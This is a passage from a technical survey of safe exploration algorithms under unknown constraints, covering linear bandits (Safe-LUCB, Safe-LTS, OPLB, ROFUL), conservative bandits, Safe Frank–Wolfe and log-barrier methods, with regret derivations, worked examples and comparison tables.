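Safe-LUCB needs its exploration phase because playing near $x^*$ may not reduce the uncertainty about the constraint there. Such plays do reduce the uncertainty about the reward, $\|x^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. But the uncertainty about the constraint at $x^*$ is $\|Bx^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, which can remain large if $Bx^*$ points in a direction that the learner rarely plays.

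The difficulty disappears if the constraint has its own unknown vector $a$ and the learner sees a noisy value of $a^\top x_t$ after each action. The learner then estimates $\theta$ and $a$ from the same actions, so $\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ bounds the error in both the reward and the constraint value of $x$. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) uses this to reach $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ without knowing the gap or exploring in a separate phase. The proof also covers the older setting in special cases, such as when $B$ is the identity matrix, so $Bx^* = x^*$.

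Their algorithm uses random sampling, but a version with a fixed bonus is easier to analyse. It comes from Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*. The learner plays the action in the pessimistic set that maximises

$$\hat\theta_t^\top x+\kappa\,\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

where the factor $\kappa$ is larger than 1. The confidence margin for the constraint keeps its ordinary size, so the learner is more optimistic about the reward than it is pessimistic about the limit.

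The proof has to show that the best value in the pessimistic set is still at least $r^*=\theta^\top x^*$, the reward of the best safe action. Let $w=\beta_t\|x^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ be the uncertainty at $x^*$, take the origin as the safe starting action, and let $b$ be its slack.

The estimate of the constraint value at $x^*$ can be too high by $w$, and the pessimistic set adds another margin of $w$. The pessimistic value at $x^*$ is therefore at most $a^\top x^*+2w\le b+2w$, which may be above the limit. Multiplying the action by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 multiplies this value by $\alpha$ as well, so the learner can certify $\alpha x^*$ for

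$$\alpha=\frac{b}{b+2w}.$$

The estimated reward of $x^*$ can be too low by $w$, but the bonus adds $\kappa w$. The value that the learner assigns to $\alpha x^*$ is then at least

$$\alpha\big(r^*+(\kappa-1)w\big)=\frac{b\,\big(r^*+(\kappa-1)w\big)}{b+2w}.$$

Multiplying out shows that this is at least $r^*$ whenever $b(\kappa-1)\ge 2r^*$, that is, whenever

$$\kappa\ge 1+\frac{2r^*}{b}.$$

The condition no longer depends on the uncertainty $w$, because the loss from shortening the action and the bonus are both proportional to $w$. A single choice of $\kappa$ therefore works in every round. If no reward exceeds 1, $\kappa=1+2/b$ is enough.

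Since the learner plays the action with the highest value, its regret in round $t$ is at most the difference between the value and the true reward of $x_t$, which is at most $(\kappa+1)\beta_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. Summing over all rounds, with $\lambda\ge L^2$, gives

$$R_T\le\Big(2+\frac2b\Big)\,\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\Big)},$$

which is $\tilde O(d\sqrt T/b)$. The gap does not appear anywhere. The price of the argument is the factor $1/b$, and Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound for a related problem that also rises as the slack shrinks.

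An example shows why an ordinary bonus is not enough. Suppose that the slack is 0.25 and that $x^*$ has a reward of 1 and a constraint value of 0.25, right at the limit. The learner's uncertainty about $x^*$ is 0.1, and it underestimates the reward and overestimates the constraint value by that amount. It also knows almost exactly that another action has a reward of 0.8. The pessimistic constraint value of $x^*$ is 0.45, so the learner can only play $0.25/0.45\approx0.56$ of it. With $\kappa=1$, the upper bound on the reward of this shortened action is 0.56, so the learner chooses the familiar action. If the two actions are orthogonal, playing the familiar one gives no information about $x^*$, and the learner can go on losing 0.2 in every round. With $\kappa=1+2/0.25=9$, the upper bound for the shortened action is 1.0, so the learner plays it. Each time, its uncertainty falls and it can certify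 a longer version. When the uncertainty is 0.01, it can play 93 percent of $x^*$.

### Random sampling in place of a bonus

In Thompson sampling, the method that Moradipari and colleagues adapted, the learner adds random noise to its estimate of $\theta$ and acts as though the result were true. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, draws

$$\tilde\theta_t=\hat\theta_t+\beta_tV_t^{-1/2}\eta_t$$

with a random vector $\eta_t$ and plays the action in the pessimistic set that maximises $\tilde\theta_t^\top x$. In the unconstrained problem, the proof requires that the noise in any given direction exceeds 1 with at least some fixed probability $p$. For Safe-LTS the threshold is $1+2LS/b$ instead. It is the same condition as before, because $LS$ is an upper bound on $r^*$. The draw is then optimistic in at least a fraction $p$ of rounds on average, which is enough for a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt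 T$ up to logarithms. Thompson sampling has the same order of regret without a constraint.

The regret bound is $\sqrt d$ times larger than the bonus method's, but the algorithm is much easier to run. In each round the learner maximises a linear function over a convex set, which standard solvers do quickly. With a bonus, it has to maximise a convex function, which is hard in general. Amani and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by replacing the ellipsoid with a larger confidence set with only $2d$ corners. The learner then solves one convex problem per corner, but the larger set adds a factor of $\sqrt d$ to the regret bound.

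In simulations of 10,000 rounds in four dimensions, Moradipari and colleagues found that the regret of Safe-LTS was of the same order as that of a Thompson sampler that knew the true safe set. They obtained lower regret by steadily reducing the noise threshold, reasoning that the learner needs less extra optimism as the pessimistic set grows, but they have no proof for this version.

They also tested a bonus method with a confidence ellipsoid enlarged by the factor $1+2LS/b$. It often did better than Safe-LTS, but they report one problem where its regret did not show $\sqrt T$ growth. The derivation above guarantees that growth if the learner enlarges only the reward's confidence set, not the constraint's. Either their version enlarged both, or 10,000 rounds were too few to show the rate. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) is a more recent paper on the sampling approach.

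### Safe on average or safe in every action

Safe-LUCB and Safe-LTS keep every action within the limit with high probability. OPLB, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, gives a weaker guarantee. In each round the learner chooses a policy, meaning a probability distribution over actions, and draws its action from it. With high probability, every policy it chooses has an average cost within the limit, but the learner may still draw an action whose own mean cost is too high.

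Pacchiano and colleagues simulate four options with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. If the average cost may not exceed 0.1, the best policy chooses the first and last options with equal probability, which gives an average cost of 0.1 and an average reward of 0.4. Half the time, it chooses the last option, whose mean cost is twice the limit. If every action had to meet the limit, the learner could only choose the first option, with a mean reward of 0.1. Limiting the average cost makes sense for a budget, but it would not protect an individual patient in a dose-finding trial.

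When the set of actions is convex, the learner can have the stronger guarantee without giving up expected reward. Instead of drawing an action at random, it can play the average action under the policy. Since reward and cost are linear, this action has the same expected reward and cost as the policy. The derivation in the previous section did this, so its bound holds together with per-round feasibility. The method doesn't work for a choice between separate options, such as four drugs, because there is no average action to play.

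OPLB also needs to know the cost of the safe action, because the factor $\kappa$ depends on the slack. If this cost is unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues have the learner repeat the safe action until it has estimated the slack to within a factor of 2. This takes between $8\log(1/\delta)/b^2$ and $32\log(1/\delta)/b^2$ rounds, where $b$ is the slack and $\delta=1/T^2$. With a slack of 0.1 and a horizon of 100,000 rounds, it would take between about 18,000 and 74,000 rounds. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with $T$, but when the slack is small, the $\sqrt T$ bound is useful only for very long horizons.

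Other bandit methods allow violations in the early rounds. For example, the algorithm in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and Li, 2021) guarantees zero violation only after an initial period.

### Choosing a direction first

The factor $\kappa$ is the same in every round, even when the constraint hardly restricts the learner. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid this factor by searching for the best action in the optimistic set. They start by observing that if the best reward is positive, the best safe action is as long as the limit allows, since any shorter action in the same direction earns less. The learner therefore has to find the right direction, and the limit determines how far to go.

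The ROFUL algorithm finds the action $\tilde x_t$ in the optimistic set with the highest ordinary upper bound on the reward. It then multiplies $\tilde x_t$ by the largest $\gamma_t\le1$ for which it can certify that the result is safe, and plays $x_t=\gamma_t\tilde x_t$. The optimistic set contains $x^*$ with high probability, so the upper bound at $\tilde x_t$ is at least $r^*$ without any extra bonus. Every action the learner plays is safe with high probability.

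The cost of scaling down follows from the definitions of the two sets. Membership in the optimistic set means that the pessimistic constraint value of $\tilde x_t$ is at most $b+2\beta_t\|\tilde x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, and a little algebra gives

$$1-\gamma_t\le\frac{2\beta_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}}{b}.$$

The learner loses reward in proportion to its uncertainty about the action it plays, and playing that action reduces the uncertainty. The regret in one round is at most $(2+2r^*/b)\,\beta_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, the same bound as with the larger bonus, so the two methods have the same worst-case guarantee. But when the constraint is loose, $\gamma_t$ is close to 1 and ROFUL behaves like an ordinary bandit algorithm, while a fixed $\kappa$ makes the learner explore more than it needs to. Hutchinson and colleagues report that ROFUL does better in simulations with looser constraints.

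| Algorithm | Constraint readings | What the learner keeps within the limit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB (Amani and colleagues) | none | every action | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ with a known positive gap, otherwise $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$ |
| Safe-LTS (Moradipari and colleagues) | noisy value | every action | $\tilde O(d^{3/2}\sqrt T)$ |
| OPLB (Pacchiano and colleagues) | noisy cost | the average under each policy | $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$ |
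| ROFUL (Hutchinson and colleagues) | noisy value | every action | $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$ |

Analyzing directions also gives better bounds for easier problems. Suppose the best action beats every safe action in any other direction by at least a fixed amount $\rho$. Hutchinson and colleagues show that ROFUL then picks a wrong direction only about $d^2/(b^2\rho^2)$ times, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that knows $\rho$ can therefore identify the right direction, after which it only has to learn how far it can go in that direction. This reduces the regret to $\tilde O(d^2/\rho+\sqrt T)$, where the dimension no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$. If the action set has finitely many directions, another of their algorithms, which eliminates directions in phases, achieves $\tilde O(\sqrt{dT})$ regret.

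### When the reward must stay near a baseline

Sometimes the reward is itself the thing to protect. A company that already has a recommendation system may accept some experiments, but no single recommendation that users would dislike much more than the current ones. In a stage-wise conservative bandit, the learner has a baseline action with known expected reward $r_b$ and must choose actions with

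$$\theta^\top x_t\ge(1-\alpha)\,r_b$$

in every round, for a fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Hutchinson and colleagues cite Khezeli and Bitar (2020) as early work on a constraint of this type. An older version of the problem applies the limit to the total reward so far, which lets a learner save up good rounds and spend them on risky ones.

This constraint depends on the reward's own parameter, as in Safe-LUCB, so the learner needs no separate readings of the constraint. The reward of the best action is at least $r_b$, so it satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least $\alpha r_b$, and the gap is positive whenever $r_b$ is positive. The learner can therefore certify the best action after a limited amount of exploration, and the $T^{2/3}$ problem does not arise.

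Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, explore by mixing a little noise into the baseline action. The learner plays

$$(1-\rho)\,x_b+\rho\,\zeta,\qquad \rho=\frac{\alpha\,r_l}{S+r_h},$$

where $\zeta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $r_l$ and $r_h$ are the lowest and highest baseline rewards. The noise costs at most $\rho S$ in reward and the smaller share of the baseline at most $\rho r_h$, so the total loss is at most $\alpha r_l$, which the constraint allows. When the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix reaches $(2L\beta/g)^2$, where $g$ is a lower bound on the gap, the learner switches to the most optimistic action in the pessimistic set.

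The amount of exploration depends on the horizon only logarithmically, but it can be very large. With a baseline reward of 0.5, $\alpha=0.1$ and $S=1$, $\rho$ is only 0.033, and in two dimensions each round adds on average about $\rho^2/2\approx0.0006$ to the smallest eigenvalue. If the best action has a reward of 0.7, so that $g=0.25$, and $L=1$ and $\beta=2$, the eigenvalue has to reach 256, which would take a single learner about 460,000 rounds.

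Afsharrad and colleagues study $N$ agents on a network who all play the same action, each seeing a noisy reward with its own unknown parameter. The agents want the action with the highest average reward. After each new action, they keep playing it while passing messages to their neighbours until they roughly agree on the average. Pooling the readings shrinks the noise term in the confidence radius by a factor of $\sqrt N$, and Afsharrad and colleagues find that the safety requirement adds only lower-order terms to the regret. The constraint applies to the average reward across the network, so an agent whose preferences differ from the average can earn well below the baseline.

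Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, consider $M$ related tasks, each with its own baseline. They assume that the reward vectors of all tasks are combinations of the same $r$ hidden features, with $r$ much smaller than both the dimension $d$ and $M$. The learner explores each task by mixing noise into the baseline action, estimates the shared features from all the tasks together, and then plays the action that looks best. The regret over all tasks is of order $\sqrt{rMT}$, compared with $dM\sqrt T$ for a learner that treats each task separately. With 100 tasks, 50 dimensions and 2 features, the second is about 350 times the first, ignoring constants and logarithms.

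The analysis assumes that the actions are independent draws from a normal distribution. This is reasonable in the first epoch, when the learner deliberately adds random noise. In later epochs the learner picks actions based on its estimates, and Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that the assumption is then restrictive. The regret bound is therefore less certain for these epochs, which make up most of a long run.

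## Frank–Wolfe and log-barrier methods for a fixed objective, 2019–2024

The bandit algorithms above rely on a linear reward, and SafeOpt becomes impractical with more than a few parameters. Neither suits many tuning problems, such as adjusting dozens of settings on a machine to minimise a fixed nonlinear function. As with SafeOpt, only the final settings have to perform well. Researchers have adapted two standard optimisation algorithms to such problems, Frank–Wolfe and the log-barrier method.

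The measure of success for these methods is sample complexity, the number of readings the learner needs to find an action whose cost is within $\epsilon$ of the best safe action's cost.

### Frank–Wolfe steps toward an estimated corner

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm minimises a smooth function $f$ over a polytope, a set bounded by linear constraints. At the current action $x_t$, it finds the corner $s$ of the polytope with the lowest value of $\langle\nabla f(x_t),s\rangle$ and moves part of the way towards it. The new action lies on the line between two allowed actions, so it is also allowed.

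Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, turned this into a safe learning algorithm, Safe Frank–Wolfe. The objective is convex and the learner sees its exact gradient, but it knows neither $A$ nor $b$ in the constraint $Ax\le b$. In each step it takes noisy readings of the constraints at $2d$ points, which lie at a distance $\omega_0$ from $x_t$ in both directions along each axis. It fits $A$ and $b$ to all readings so far by least squares, finds the best corner $\hat s_t$ of the estimated polytope, and moves to

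$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\frac{1}{t+2}\,(\hat s_t-x_t).$$

The estimated polytope has no safety margin, so the corner $\hat s_t$ may be unsafe, but the learner stays safe by moving only part of the way toward it. If every corner it headed for lay exactly on a true limit, each step would multiply the slack in that limit by $1-1/(t+2)$, leaving $1/(t+1)$ of the starting slack after $t$ steps. A starting slack of 1 would shrink to 0.1 after 9 steps and 0.01 after 99.

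The pessimistic set contains $x_t$ as long as this margin exceeds the uncertainty about the constraints at $x_t$, which falls like one over the square root of the number of readings. The total number of readings must therefore grow like $t^2$. But the estimated corners are slightly wrong, and their errors add up like $1+1/2+1/3+\dots$, which requires an extra factor of $(\ln t)^2$ in the number of readings. With $4C_nt(\ln t)^2$ readings in step $t$, for a constant $C_n$, all iterates stay in the pessimistic set with probability at least $1-\delta$.

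After $T$ steps, the cost of Safe Frank–Wolfe is within order $(\ln T)/T$ of the optimum, so it needs $\tilde O(1/\epsilon)$ steps and $\tilde O(d^3/\epsilon^2)$ constraint readings to get within $\epsilon$. The constant $C_n$ grows with the inverse square of both the starting slack and $\omega_0$. It depends on $\omega_0$ because readings taken close together give a poor estimate of a constraint's slope. It also grows when the polytope has sharp corners, since a small error in two nearly parallel constraints moves their intersection a long way.

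These constants can be large. On a test problem with box constraints and a noise level of 0.01, Usmanova and colleagues computed $C_n=24d^2$, which for 15 steps in ten dimensions comes to about four million readings. They also tried an adaptive variant, in which the learner measures around $x_t$ until the pessimistic set contains the next iterate, then moves. This variant used far fewer readings and does not require the learner to know the constants in $C_n$.

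Another test compared Safe Frank–Wolfe with a learner that took the same number of readings, 5,500, all near its starting point, and then optimised inside a fixed pessimistic set. Safe Frank–Wolfe came closer to the optimum. Its readings were more spread out and therefore more informative, and it sought the best action in the true safe set, which may lie outside the fixed pessimistic set.

The guarantee covers the iterates but not the points where the learner measures, which may lie up to $\omega_0$ outside the safe set. A learner that must satisfy the constraints in every round can tighten each limit by $S\omega_0$, where $S$ bounds the length of the rows of $A$, and it then converges to the best action in the smaller set. In the box problem, with $\omega_0=0.01$, this would raise the final objective value by about 0.01.

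### Longer steps and a doubtful safety proof

Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints*, extended the method to noisy gradients and non-convex objectives. Finding the global optimum of a non-convex function is too much to ask in general, so their algorithm, Reliable Frank–Wolfe, looks for an action $x$ with

$$\max_{v\in\mathcal{X}^s}\ \langle\nabla f(x),\,x-v\rangle\le\epsilon .$$

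The algorithm looks for a safe action from which no move to another safe action would improve the objective by more than $\epsilon$, as estimated from the gradient. With exact gradients, it needs $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ gradients and $\tilde O(d^2/\epsilon^2)$ constraint readings. With noisy gradients, it needs $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^3)$ gradients and $\tilde O(d^2/\epsilon^4)$ readings. The gradient counts match the best possible for known constraints, so in theory, not knowing the constraints adds only the constraint readings.

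The algorithm takes longer steps to reach these counts. With exact gradients and a non-convex objective, step $t$ covers a fraction $1/\sqrt{t+2}$ of the distance to the corner. A learner that always heads for the same corner would have about a billionth of its starting slack left after 100 steps. Fereydounian and colleagues argue that the iterates still remain safe, using a comparison with a slightly shrunken polytope.

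A one-dimensional example casts doubt on this. Suppose the learner minimizes $-x$, which satisfies all their assumptions, with an unknown upper limit on $x$. At each step the learner moves toward its current estimate of the limit, so after 100 steps its position is practically a weighted average of those estimates. With symmetric noise, the estimates are about as likely to be too high as too low, so the learner ends up beyond the true limit about half the time. Taking more measurements reduces the size of the violation but hardly changes its probability.

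For convex objectives with exact gradients, the step size is $2/(t+2)$, which equals 1 in the first step, so the learner moves all the way to the estimated limit. Of the four step-size rules, only $1/(t+2)$, used for convex objectives with noisy gradients, keeps the margin from shrinking faster than the estimation error. The safety guarantees for the other three rules do not seem to hold as stated. A learner could restore them by moving only as far as the pessimistic set allows, but the proofs of the gradient counts do not cover these shorter steps.

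### A barrier in place of a model

Both Frank–Wolfe methods rebuild the safe set from estimates, which is practical because a linear constraint has only a few unknown numbers. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) presents LB-SGD, a form of stochastic gradient descent that needs only the constraint values and slopes at the current action, not a model of the safe set.

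Write the constraints as $c_i(x)\le0$ for $i=1,\dots,m$, and let $\alpha_i(x)=-c_i(x)$ be the margin to limit $i$. The functions may be nonlinear and even non-convex, but they must be smooth, meaning that their gradients change at a rate of at most $M$, a constant that the learner knows. The learner also has a starting action with positive slack. It minimises the barrier function

$$B_\eta(x)=f(x)-\eta\sum_{i=1}^m\log\alpha_i(x),$$

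where $\eta>0$ is a small weight. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as a margin goes to zero, so $B_\eta$ rises to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. Interior-point methods, a standard way to solve linear programs, use the same idea. They rely on barriers with special curvature properties, which nobody can construct for a constraint they do not know.

The gradient of the barrier is

$$\nabla B_\eta(x)=\nabla f(x)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\nabla c_i(x)}{\alpha_i(x)} .$$

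Because the margin is in the denominator, halving it doubles the push away from that limit. Deep inside the safe set, the push is weak and the learner mostly minimizes the objective. For convex problems, the objective value at the minimizer of $B_\eta$ is at most $m\eta$ above the best safe value, so a small $\eta$ gives a nearly optimal action.

An infinitely high barrier does not stop a learner that moves in discrete steps, since a long step can start on one side of the boundary and land on the other. LB-SGD therefore limits the length of each step according to the margins. Let $\theta_i$ be the slope of constraint $i$ along the direction of the step. A step of length $s$ can raise the constraint by at most $|\theta_i|s+Ms^2/2$. If

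$$s\le\frac{\alpha_i}{2|\theta_i|+\sqrt{\alpha_iM}}\quad\text{for every } i,$$

this rise is at most $\alpha_i/2$, so at least half of every margin remains after the step. Starting from a safe action, the learner can never cross a limit. A second cap on the step ensures that the barrier function decreases, and it depends on how sharply the barrier curves at the current action.

With noisy readings, the learner replaces each margin by a lower confidence bound and each slope by an upper one. If each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/(mT)$, a run of $T$ steps is safe with probability at least about $1-\delta$. An earlier version of the method used a Lipschitz constant to limit the steps, as SafeOpt does. Usmanova and colleagues prefer the smoothness constant because the steepest slope anywhere in the set can be far larger than the slope at the current action.

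### One step with numbers

Let the objective be $f(x)=-x$ and the constraint be $c(x)=x^2-1\le0$, so $M=2$. The best safe action is $x=1$. With $\eta=0.1$, the barrier function has its minimum at $x\approx0.905$, where the objective is 0.095 higher than at the best action, just under the bound of $m\eta=0.1$.

Suppose that the learner is at $x=0.6$. Its margin is $1-0.36=0.64$ and the slope of the constraint is 1.2. The gradient of the barrier is

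$$-1+0.1\times\frac{1.2}{0.64}\approx-0.81,$$

so the learner should move to the right. An ordinary gradient step with step size 1 would take it to 1.41, well over the limit. The safety rule allows a length of at most

$$\frac{0.64}{2\times1.2+\sqrt{0.64\times2}}\approx0.181 .$$

At $0.781$ the margin would be 0.39, which is more than half of 0.64, as guaranteed. The cap for progress is tighter here. The curvature bound at 0.6 is $10\eta M/\alpha+8\eta\theta^2/\alpha^2\approx5.94$, and dividing the gradient by this bound gives a step of about 0.137. The learner moves to 0.737, where its margin is 0.46.

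Now suppose the learner knows the slope but has only noisy readings of the constraint. The readings average to a margin of 0.65, and the learner subtracts 0.06 to allow for error. With a margin of 0.59, the same formulas give a step of about 0.122. Near the boundary, the learner moves back to the left. At $x=0.95$, for example, the margin is just under 0.1 and the gradient of the barrier is about $+0.95$.

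### Why the barrier method needs so many readings

The learner has to estimate $1/\alpha_i$ from noisy readings of the margin $\alpha_i$. An error of size $e$ in the margin changes the coefficient $\eta/\alpha_i$ in the barrier gradient by roughly $\eta e/\alpha_i^2$. Near the best action the margin is of order $\eta$, so the error in the gradient is about $e/\eta$. Keeping it below $\eta$ requires $e\le\eta^2$, and therefore on the order of $1/\eta^4$ readings per step.

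The learner takes on the order of $1/\eta^3$ steps for non-convex problems, $1/\eta^2$ for convex ones, and $1/\eta$ for strongly convex ones, whose curvature is at least some positive constant. Since the accuracy $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\eta$ up to logarithms, the learner needs $O(1/\epsilon^7)$, $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^6)$ and $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^5)$ readings in total, respectively. For non-convex problems, $\epsilon$ measures how nearly an action satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, so the learner may end up at a local optimum.

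These totals assume that the learner also receives noisy gradients. If it sees only values, it estimates each gradient from the differences between readings at $x_t$ and at random points on a small sphere around $x_t$. The step rule also limits the radius of this sphere, so all points measured are safe with high probability. Using only values increases the totals by a factor of $d^2$. The dependence on $\epsilon$ stays the same, because estimating the gradients this way also takes about $1/\eta^4$ readings per step.

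For a smooth convex problem with known constraints, the best practical method that Usmanova and colleagues cite needs $O(d^2/\epsilon^3)$ readings. The bound for LB-SGD, which handles unknown constraints, is larger by a factor of $1/\epsilon^3$, which they call the "price of safety" and which is 1,000 at $\epsilon=0.1$. They knew of no lower bound for unknown constraints, so part of this factor may come from the method. LB-SGD uses only a fresh batch of readings at each iterate, whereas Safe Frank–Wolfe fits its polytope to all readings so far.

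The rates also hide a constant that depends on the number of constraints. The proof shows that the margins never fall below $q\eta$, where

$$q=\frac12\left(\frac{l}{4L(2m+1)}\right)^m .$$

Here $L$ bounds the slopes of the constraints, and $l\le L$ measures how steeply the constraints near the boundary rise in a common direction. Even in the best case, $l=L$, four constraints give $q\approx3\times10^{-7}$, and the required number of readings per step grows like $1/q^4$. With more than one or two constraints, the theorem gives little information about realistic sample sizes.

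In practice LB-SGD does much better than that. On a convex problem in four dimensions, it needed fewer readings than SafeOpt and ran in 0.8 seconds, compared with 213 for a heuristic version of SafeOpt and 41 for the variant that runs SafeOpt along one line at a time. On a non-convex problem in four dimensions, it did better than SafeOpt and about as well as the line variant. The convex test used only about $d/2$ readings per step, with a noise level of 0.001, so these results show the method can work but do not test its guarantee.

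The survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) still describes LB-SGD as state of the art for safely tuning control policies. It adds that the safety guarantee requires a safe starting point, noise that satisfies the assumptions, and the prescribed rules for step sizes and sampling.

### Several exact values per round

Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback*, study a learner that sees no gradients and whose loss function may change in every round. In each round the learner plays $d+1$ points, $x_t$ and $x_t$ shifted by a small distance $h$ along each axis. It incurs their average loss and sees the exact loss and constraint values at every point. Dividing the differences from the values at $x_t$ by $h$ gives estimates of both gradients, with errors proportional to $h$.

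They assume a single constraint $c(x)\le0$ whose curvature lies between two known positive numbers $\mu$ and $M$. From one value and one gradient, the learner can then bound the constraint everywhere, and it gets the optimistic and pessimistic sets without any statistics. Apart from a small correction for the gradient error, the optimistic set is

$$\Big\{x\in\mathcal{X}:\ c(x_t)+\nabla c(x_t)^\top(x-x_t)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|x-x_t\|^2\le0\Big\},$$

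and the pessimistic set has $M$ in place of $\mu$. Each inequality describes a ball. If $x_t$ is on the limit, the two balls touch there, so close to $x_t$ the two sets almost agree. Their algorithm updates a target by gradient descent on the optimistic set. It then moves the played point from $x_t$ toward the target as far as the pessimistic set allows, and scales it down a little so that the shifted points are safe too.

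Because the values are exact, the learner never violates the constraint, whereas the methods above can only make a violation unlikely. The regret is at most

$$2DG\sqrt{d\Big(\frac d4+\frac M\mu-1\Big)T}+1,$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the action set and $G$ bounds the gradients of the losses. This is of order $d\sqrt T$, but the bound says nothing about linear constraints, for which $\mu$ is zero.

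It also depends on exact values, because the proof needs a distance $h$ of at most $1/(GT)$. With $G=1$ and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, noise of size 0.01 in the values would cause an error of about 100 in the estimate of a gradient whose length is at most 1.

### What each kind of feedback gives

*Safe and Efficient Online Convex Optimization with Linear Budget Constraints* (Liu and Liu, 2024) studies a limit on the total over all rounds. The learner sees loss gradients and the constraint value at the action it plays. It achieves $O(\sqrt T)$ regret with zero cumulative violation, but the constraint may not hold in every round.

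The table compares Frank–Wolfe and log-barrier methods with the other methods. For fixed objectives, it gives the rates for convex problems and counts measurements of the constraint unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | What the learner sees | Constraint | Source | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | exact gradients, noisy constraint values | linear | Safe Frank–Wolfe (Usmanova and colleagues) | $\tilde O(d^3/\epsilon^2)$ readings |
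| fixed | noisy gradients, noisy constraint values | linear | Reliable Frank–Wolfe (Fereydounian and colleagues) | $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)$ gradients, $\tilde O(d^2/\epsilon^4)$ readings |
| fixed | noisy values and gradients of all functions | smooth | LB-SGD (Usmanova and colleagues) | $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^6)$ readings |
| fixed | noisy values only | smooth | LB-SGD (Usmanova and colleagues) | $\tilde O(d^2/\epsilon^6)$ readings |
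| changing | full losses, noisy constraint values | linear | Chaudhary and Kalathil | $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$ regret |
| changing | full losses, noisy constraint values | linear | Hutchinson and colleagues | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ regret |
| changing | constraint value and gradient at the played action | strongly convex | an earlier paper by Hutchinson and Alizadeh | $O(\sqrt T)$ regret |
| changing | exact values at $d+1$ points | strongly convex | Hutchinson and Alizadeh | $O(d\sqrt T)$ regret |
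| changing | loss gradients, constraint value at the played action | linear budget | Liu and Liu | $O(\sqrt T)$ regret, total within budget |

The shape of the constraint matters at least as much as the feedback. With $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, Safe Frank–Wolfe needs $10^5$ readings, while LB-SGD needs $10^8$ if it observes only values. Safe Frank–Wolfe assumes a linear constraint, so it can combine readings from all the actions it has tried, whereas LB-SGD learns only about the neighbourhood of its current action. Part of the difference comes from the exact objective gradients that Safe Frank–Wolfe receives.

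Noise does more damage when the constraints change. With exact values, the learner can keep both its regret and the sum of the positive excesses close to $\sqrt T$. Aggarwal proves that noisy values can make this impossible for any algorithm.

### From sample complexity to regret

For a fixed convex objective, a regret bound implies a sample complexity bound. If a learner has regret $R_T$ after $T$ rounds, the objective value at the average of its actions exceeds that of the best safe action by at most $R_T/T$. Regret of order $\sqrt T$ therefore gives accuracy $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

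A bound on the number of readings does not translate directly into a regret bound, even when the objective never changes, because regret also counts the loss in rounds spent measuring. Safe Frank–Wolfe reaches accuracy $\epsilon$ after about $1/\epsilon^2$ readings, but its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ rather than $\sqrt T$, ignoring constants and logarithms, if each reading is a round and each measuring point must be safe. The learner then has to tighten the limits in proportion to the measuring distance $\omega_0$, which adds about $\omega_0$ to the regret in each round. A smaller $\omega_0$ makes the readings less informative. The accuracy after $n$ readings is about $1/(\omega_0\sqrt n)$, which adds about $\sqrt T/\omega_0$ to the regret over $T$ rounds. The total, $T\omega_0+\sqrt T/\omega_0$, is smallest when $\omega_0=T^{-1/4}$, which gives the $T^{3/4}$ rate. For LB-SGD on convex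 problems, $1/\epsilon^6$ readings correspond to an accuracy of $T^{-1/6}$ and regret of about $T^{5/6}$.

Changing losses add another difficulty. Both methods stay near one action for many rounds while they average their measurements. With a fixed objective, the gradient at that action is still correct when the learner moves. If the loss changes in every round, the learner sees each function only once, and an unfavourable change can leave it with high losses for a whole batch of rounds before it reacts. Safe Frank–Wolfe moves only about $\sqrt T$ times over $T$ rounds. The proofs also no longer apply, because they rely on each step lowering the same function, and a step that lowers the loss in one round may raise it in the next.

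Usmanova and colleagues named regret guarantees as a next step in 2019. Chaudhary and Kalathil proved the first regret guarantee for an objective that changes between rounds in 2021, using separate rounds to measure the constraint and to optimise.

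## Changing costs and explore-first methods, 2021–2023

Chaudhary and Kalathil's Safe Online Projected Gradient Descent (SO-PGD) measures the constraint near the safe starting action for a fixed number of rounds, then minimises the changing losses inside the pessimistic set. Its regret is $\tilde O(T^{2/3})$, the same rate that Safe-LUCB achieves when the gap is unknown. Safe-LUCB does better when the gap is known, but Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that knowing the gap is not a meaningful assumption when the losses vary arbitrarily. The best fixed action then depends on future losses.

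### Exploration, estimation and descent

For the first $T_0$ rounds the learner ignores the losses and plays

$$x_t=(1-\gamma)\,x^s+\gamma\,\zeta_t,\qquad \gamma=\frac{b_{\min}}{S},$$

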